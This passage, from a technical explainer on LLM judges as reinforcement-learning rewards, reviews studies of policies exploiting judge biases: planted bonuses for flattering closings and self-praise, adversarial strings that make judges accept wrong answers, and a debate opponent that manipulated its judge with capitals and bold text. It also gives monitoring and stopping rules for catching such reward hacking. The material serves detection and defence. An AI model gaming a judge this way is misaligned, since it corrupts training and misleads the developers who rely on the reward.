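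where *k* is the number of judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could bring the total above 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Qwen3-32B alone got 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, which happened on 319 of 1,000 items, they were wrong on 29 of those 319. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

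Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people often disagreed about them too. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed and found that disagreement explained only a small part of the gap. The study used fixed examples, but a panel also failed as a training reward in the self-training experiment. Having one judge commit to its own answer first worked far better in that experiment.

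If two judges each have a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.10 and their errors are independent, requiring both to accept an answer lowers the FPR to 0.01. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39 among both right and wrong answers, the FPR falls only to about 0.045.

### Training a judge against known biases

A developer may know that a judge favours long or confident answers without knowing how often this leads to an error. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes training judges to resist 12 such biases. The researchers took pairs of answers in which one was clearly better and added worse answers with an attractive but irrelevant feature, such as an invented citation or a flattering tone. They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to reward the judge for still choosing the better answer.

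Adding a bias overturned 26.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts before training that included biased examples, and 10.8% afterwards. The same training without those examples reduced the figure to 20.7%, so more than a third of the improvement came from ordinary practice at judging. But the judge trained without the biased examples did slightly better on all four general tests of judging.

The trained judge was right more often when a bias was present (77.4%) than when it wasn't (72.1%), whereas before training the biases had made it less accurate. In most of the test pairs, the irrelevant feature was attached to the worse answer, so the judge may have learned the opposite bias and begun to treat a citation or a confident tone as a bad sign. Such a judge might reject the chatbot's answer about antibiotics because it cites a review. Zhou and colleagues tested their judges only on fixed examples,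 so it is unclear what a policy trained with them would learn.

Training a judge against its known weaknesses has worked inside reinforcement learning in at least one case. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Li, Wu and Liu searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Averaged over ten training runs, the number of wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that wrong acceptances had caused across two datasets. But a new search found strings that made the improved judges accept wrong answers between 9% and 31% of the time.

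### Changing how the judge is asked

Prompting methods are cheaper than training a judge, but their benefits vary from one judge to another. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) compared nine methods on five judges, using fixed pairs of answers throughout. The most successful method asked the judge to reason step by step and score the answers against a rubric, then repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. Conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. On 400 ordinary conversations, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. Both gains remain significant after allowing for the number of comparisons, though the paper is inconsistent about whether a third gain does. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed.

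Swapping the order without the extra reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is designed to look attractive. One answer in each pair is clearly better, so every tie counts as a mistake. The loss would probably be smaller in training, where a tie provides no signal but doesn't push the policy the wrong way.

The largest bias was towards formatting. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with headings and bullet points. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's preference, measured as the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one, from 0.68 to 0.49. The combined method, which had improved Claude's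 agreement with people the most, raised the preference slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A developer who chose a method by agreement alone could leave in place a bias that policies have already learned to exploit. Removing the formatting before the answers are judged would be more reliable, unless the user asked for it.

Requiring evidence before a score also made judges much less sensitive to irrelevant labels, though again only on fixed examples.

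### Dropping rubric criteria at random

A judge with a rubric checks the same criteria at every training step, so a policy that finds an easy way to satisfy one of them can collect the reward throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) proposed removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. The judge scores all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. An answer that beats the others only because it is "well organised" loses its advantage whenever that criterion is removed, while an answer that is better in several ways usually keeps it. The paper presents this as an intuition rather than a proven explanation.

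The method was tested while training Qwen3 models, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a check. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, the score Claude gave peaked at about step 200, then fell by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. Dropout raised the average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4%. On medical questions, the largest gain was three points, for a smaller model.

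Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Peak scores were similar, at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it on science, and 31.2% and 31.5% on medicine, so the method mostly helps developers who train for too long. It also can't add a criterion missing from the rubric, such as a penalty for false claims.

Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the effect of removing criteria at random. If two criteria both cover clear language and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues found that removing similar criteria together improved Claude's scores further.

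### Adding an opponent

Google DeepMind's debate training, also from August 2026, helps the judge find mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton) describes a method in which one model solves a problem and a second argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both and decides whether the solution is correct, and that verdict becomes the reward. After training, the developers keep only the solver's first answer from the debate.

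The team tested this during training on competition maths, where it could compare the judge's verdicts with known answers. When the judge worked alone, its rewards kept rising while the policy's accuracy peaked early and then fell. With an opponent, accuracy rose higher and stayed there. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy with the judge alone and the best with the true answers. If those two accuracies were 50% and 70%, for example, debate would reach 59%.

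The opponent also learned to manipulate the judge by writing in bold and capital letters and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Accuracy collapsed in early experiments that did not limit the length of the opponent's visible argument. The limit prevented this, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that it might also keep the opponent from explaining a subtle mistake.

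Debate may be harder to use on medical advice than on maths. An opponent could insist that "side effects" and "adverse effects" differ, or that rhinosinusitis isn't the condition in the review, and judges have rejected correct answers for such reasons even when no opponent prompted them to. Rewarding a model for making these objections could reduce wrong acceptances but increase wrong rejections, so a developer would need to measure both again with the opponent present.

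## Monitoring a run and deciding when to stop it

A judge that did well in its initial audit can get worse during training, because the policy keeps changing the answers the judge has to grade. Gupta and Joshi cite a test outside training in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Records have to begin before the first update, because without a starting value nobody can tell later whether a judge that passes 70% of answers has always done so.

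### What to record

| Record | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | It rises while expert marks stay flat |
| Anchor check or fresh expert labels | Accuracy falls, or drops further behind the pass rate |
| FPR and FNR on current answers | FPR rises, or J falls towards zero |
| Tied scores | In more and more groups, every answer gets the same score |
| Length and vocabulary | Answers grow longer, or the answers that pass use fewer terms for the same thing |
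| Results by topic | One topic gets worse while the average holds steady |

The pass rate means little without the anchor check. In the experiment with a hidden answer key, it climbed above 90% while accuracy stayed near 20%. Ties are similarly ambiguous. If all the answers to most questions pass, the policy may have learned to answer them correctly, or the judge may be passing everything.

For the antibiotics question, a developer could count how many passing answers say "side effects" and how many say "adverse effects". If nearly all use one term after 200 steps, the policy has probably learned the judge's preferred wording, and a falling FNR doesn't mean the judge has improved. Repeating the synonym test shows whether the judge still rejects the other term.

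A judge may be much less reliable on long outputs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web-browsing agents in which one judge recognised 84% of the successes among the shortest runs but only 18% among the longest. Length may not be the cause of the drop, but a policy whose outputs keep growing could still reach lengths at which the judge is unreliable.

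Average accuracy can also hide lost abilities. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained on their own majority answers that lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

Software can track most of these measures throughout the run. Every ten steps, Lyu and colleagues had the policy answer 100 held-out questions twice. They counted a flaw as exploited once the share of wrong answers that used it and passed was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive checks. Comparing against the starting level keeps the judge's original errors from triggering a false alarm, and requiring two checks guards against one odd sample. Their software had the correct answers, so it could identify the wrong ones. For medical advice, where software may have no answer key, a developer could apply the same rule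 to the share of answers with a suspicious feature, such as a stock closing sentence, and call in experts when it rises.

### Biases planted in a rubric judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge to see how long a policy would take to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, June 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. The researchers rewarded the policy with the total but recorded the two scores separately to see when it began to collect the bonus. The table shows the training step at which exploitation took hold.

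| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words or phrases | 116 | 91 |
| Polite or reassuring closing | Never | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| Fixed three-part format | 301 | Never |

These steps depend on how common the feature must be before it counts as exploited. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. For the three-part format, the results ranged from step 301 to step 443.

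Features that were associated with good answers early in training tended to spread sooner. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, took more than 450 steps to spread. This pattern is tentative because it is based on only six exploited runs, but a developer who had stopped checking at step 300 would have missed self-praise in both sets of tasks.

A general benchmark might not have shown the damage either. On HealthBench, the policy rewarded for reassuring closings scored 43.2, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, they scored 10.7 and 10.6 respectively.

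The researchers then gave an auditing agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate rubric score. It detected all six cases of exploitation, and its estimates of when they began were off from the reference step by 20 steps on average. The audit cost about five cents a run. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps missed three of the six cases. A friendly closing looks harmless in a single answer, and the pattern is visible only when someone compares answers from different stages of training.

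The agent read the logs after training had finished, so the test doesn't show that it would have flagged the problem in time. Wang and colleagues report its results only for the six exploited runs, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The agent was also better at identifying when the behavior changed than at describing the change, and it described the reassuring closings as padding with "meta-commentary". All the planted biases were simple habits of style, and a policy that had learned to write plausible medical errors would probably be harder to catch.

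People can use the agent's method, which is to compare early and late answers, pick out a suspicious feature, count how often it appears at several points in the run, and then read closely around the point where it starts to rise. Looking only at the start and end of the run isn't enough. In one exploratory test, an agent that did this put the start of exploitation at step 631 instead of 116.

### How many answers the experts should mark

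If experts mark 200 answers and find 55% of them right, the standard error is

√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points, so true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 48% to 62%. To detect a five-point change between two independent samples, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change, each sample needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,550 answers

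With 200 answers in each sample, the developer would detect that change only about one time in six.

Using the same questions both times can lower the number considerably, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains. Some questions are harder than others, and two separate samples may differ in difficulty by chance. With the same questions, that difference disappears and only the changed answers matter. Suppose 12.5% of questions go from right to wrong between two versions of the policy, and 7.5% go from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by five points, and the required number is

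(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 − 0.05²) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 620 questions

Experts then mark 1,240 answers in total instead of 3,100. The saving shrinks if more answers change in both directions. Experts should mark the old and new answers in one shuffled set, or a change in their strictness could look like a change in the policy. The questions must also stay out of training. If several questions concern the same text, the true standard error may be much larger than the usual estimate. Miller found one benchmark where it was three times as large.

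A sample of 200 is still large enough to show that a judge has drifted badly. Suppose the judge now passes 75% of answers, and experts find that 54% are right. If the judge passes 100 of the 108 right answers and 50 of the 92 wrong ones, its FPR is 0.54 and its J is 0.38. The gap between pass rate and accuracy is 21 points, plus or minus about seven. The sample is too small to detect a drop in accuracy of a few points, but it leaves little doubt that the pass rate overstates accuracy.

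Frequent checks create false alarms. Ameur and colleagues ran 200 simulated trials in which they recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every new output, and in almost half of them the interval excluded the true value at some point. A confidence sequence, which is a wider interval that stays valid however often someone checks it, excluded the true value in one trial. It assumes that the model isn't changing, so it suits labelling outputs from one saved version of the policy. Across a whole run, it is simpler to fix the dates of expert checks beforehand and confirm any bad result on new answers.

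### Using a second judge as the check

A second judge is cheaper than experts, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Kohli found that nine judges provided about as much information as two independent votes, and some policies trained against one judge have also received undeservedly high scores from a stronger one.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how often three small judges from different companies all accepted the same false claim. Zhou and Lin made the false claims by changing a number or a name in claims known to be true. Without a reference, all three judges accepted a false claim 3 times as often as expected from independent errors for one kind of change, and 18 times as often for the other. A rule that consults an expert only when judges disagree would miss all of these cases. When given a trusted reference, the same three judges never all accepted a false claim.

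Giving a second judge evidence that the first one lacks, such as a reference answer, matters more than choosing a judge from a different developer. Without that evidence, a second judge can still signal a problem. If the two judges begin to disagree more often, experts should look at the answers, but they shouldn't skip their regular checks just because the judges continue to agree.

Ameur and colleagues recommend a random expert audit as the main check, and a panel of judges only as a supplement. In one simulation, experts marked a random 12% of a model's outputs, and the researchers used those marks to correct the judge's verdicts on the rest. The estimated success rate was off by about 2 points on average. When they instead corrected the verdicts using error rates from a separate set of 4,800 labelled outputs, the average error was 7.7 points.

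### When the experts disagree

Experts can also disagree about the check. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, mostly over borderline answers. Replacing an unusually strict physician would rarely help, since consistent differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks.

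Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that doctors disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the patient's age or history to a contested question is therefore worth trying before asking more doctors. It won't settle most cases, because these avoidable problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

If some answers remain contested, the developer can calculate accuracy twice, as in the initial audit, counting them all as right and then all as wrong. With 100 right answers, 80 wrong and 20 contested, accuracy lies between 50% and 60%. If accuracy drops from one check to the next under both counts, the contested answers can't explain the drop. If it drops under only one count, the experts need to clarify the criterion before anyone attributes the drop to the policy.

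### Continuing, pausing, going back or dropping the judge

None of these studies tests a complete stopping rule, but together they support a simple one. Training can continue as long as expert-marked accuracy is rising, or flat within its margin of error, and the gap between that accuracy and the judge's pass rate isn't widening. Flat accuracy alone is a poor reason to stop, since random errors can slow learning without reversing it.

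The developer should pause the run and collect new labels when the pass rate, length, vocabulary or ties change sharply and the developer can't explain the change from existing labels. Pausing takes some time, but exploitation can spread quickly. In five of the six exploited runs with planted biases, use of the rewarded feature grew by at least 40% in the next 100 steps. Experts should mark a random sample of current answers to estimate the error rates. They should also read some answers of a kind the judge has only recently begun to pass, but leave those out of the estimate.

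The developer should return to an earlier version if a second sample confirms that accuracy has fallen, or if the wrong answers that pass share a habit that the judge rewards. The best choice is the last version saved before the habit began to spread, even if the judge scored later versions higher. In the example with a gap of 21 points, the developer would read the 50 wrong answers that passed to look for such a habit. The developer also needs to repair the judge before resuming training, and one repair may not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw by rule in each of four runs, the policy exploited another every time.

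The developer should stop using a judge to supply the reward when its J on current answers is near zero or negative, or when exploitation keeps returning after repairs. If this happens on only one topic, the developer can remove that topic from training and keep the judge for the others. A judge that no longer supplies the reward can still be used to select answers for experts to read.

In a loop that edits prompts, the same checks apply after each accepted edit. Reverting an edit is easier because the developer only has to restore the old text.

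### What to report afterwards

In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi proposed a reporting protocol because studies seldom describe their judges well enough for others to reproduce the errors. They ask researchers to identify the judge, its version and its settings, and to state separately what scored the final evaluation. They also ask for the judge's FPR and FNR, or J with an interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. Researchers would also report how often the judge gives an unusable response and whether attempts to fool it succeed.

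For the training itself, the protocol requires researchers to report a trusted measure of correctness alongside the judge's reward, results from several runs, and results for both the best and the final version of the policy. Reporting only the best version would hide a later decline. Researchers must also report the chance that at least one of several attempts is right, because training on wrong labels can reduce that chance below the starting model's. They shouldn't treat varied outputs as proof that training is healthy.

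The evaluation should cover more than one model family, break results down by problem and category, and include comparisons with random rewards and with rewards for format alone. Its benchmarks should be newer than the models' training data. Researchers should check their reference answers and publish the judge's verdicts with their code, so that others can look for patterns in the errors.

The protocol is designed to make finished studies comparable, so it requires error rates only at the start and end. Someone who may have to stop a run also needs them while it is in progress.
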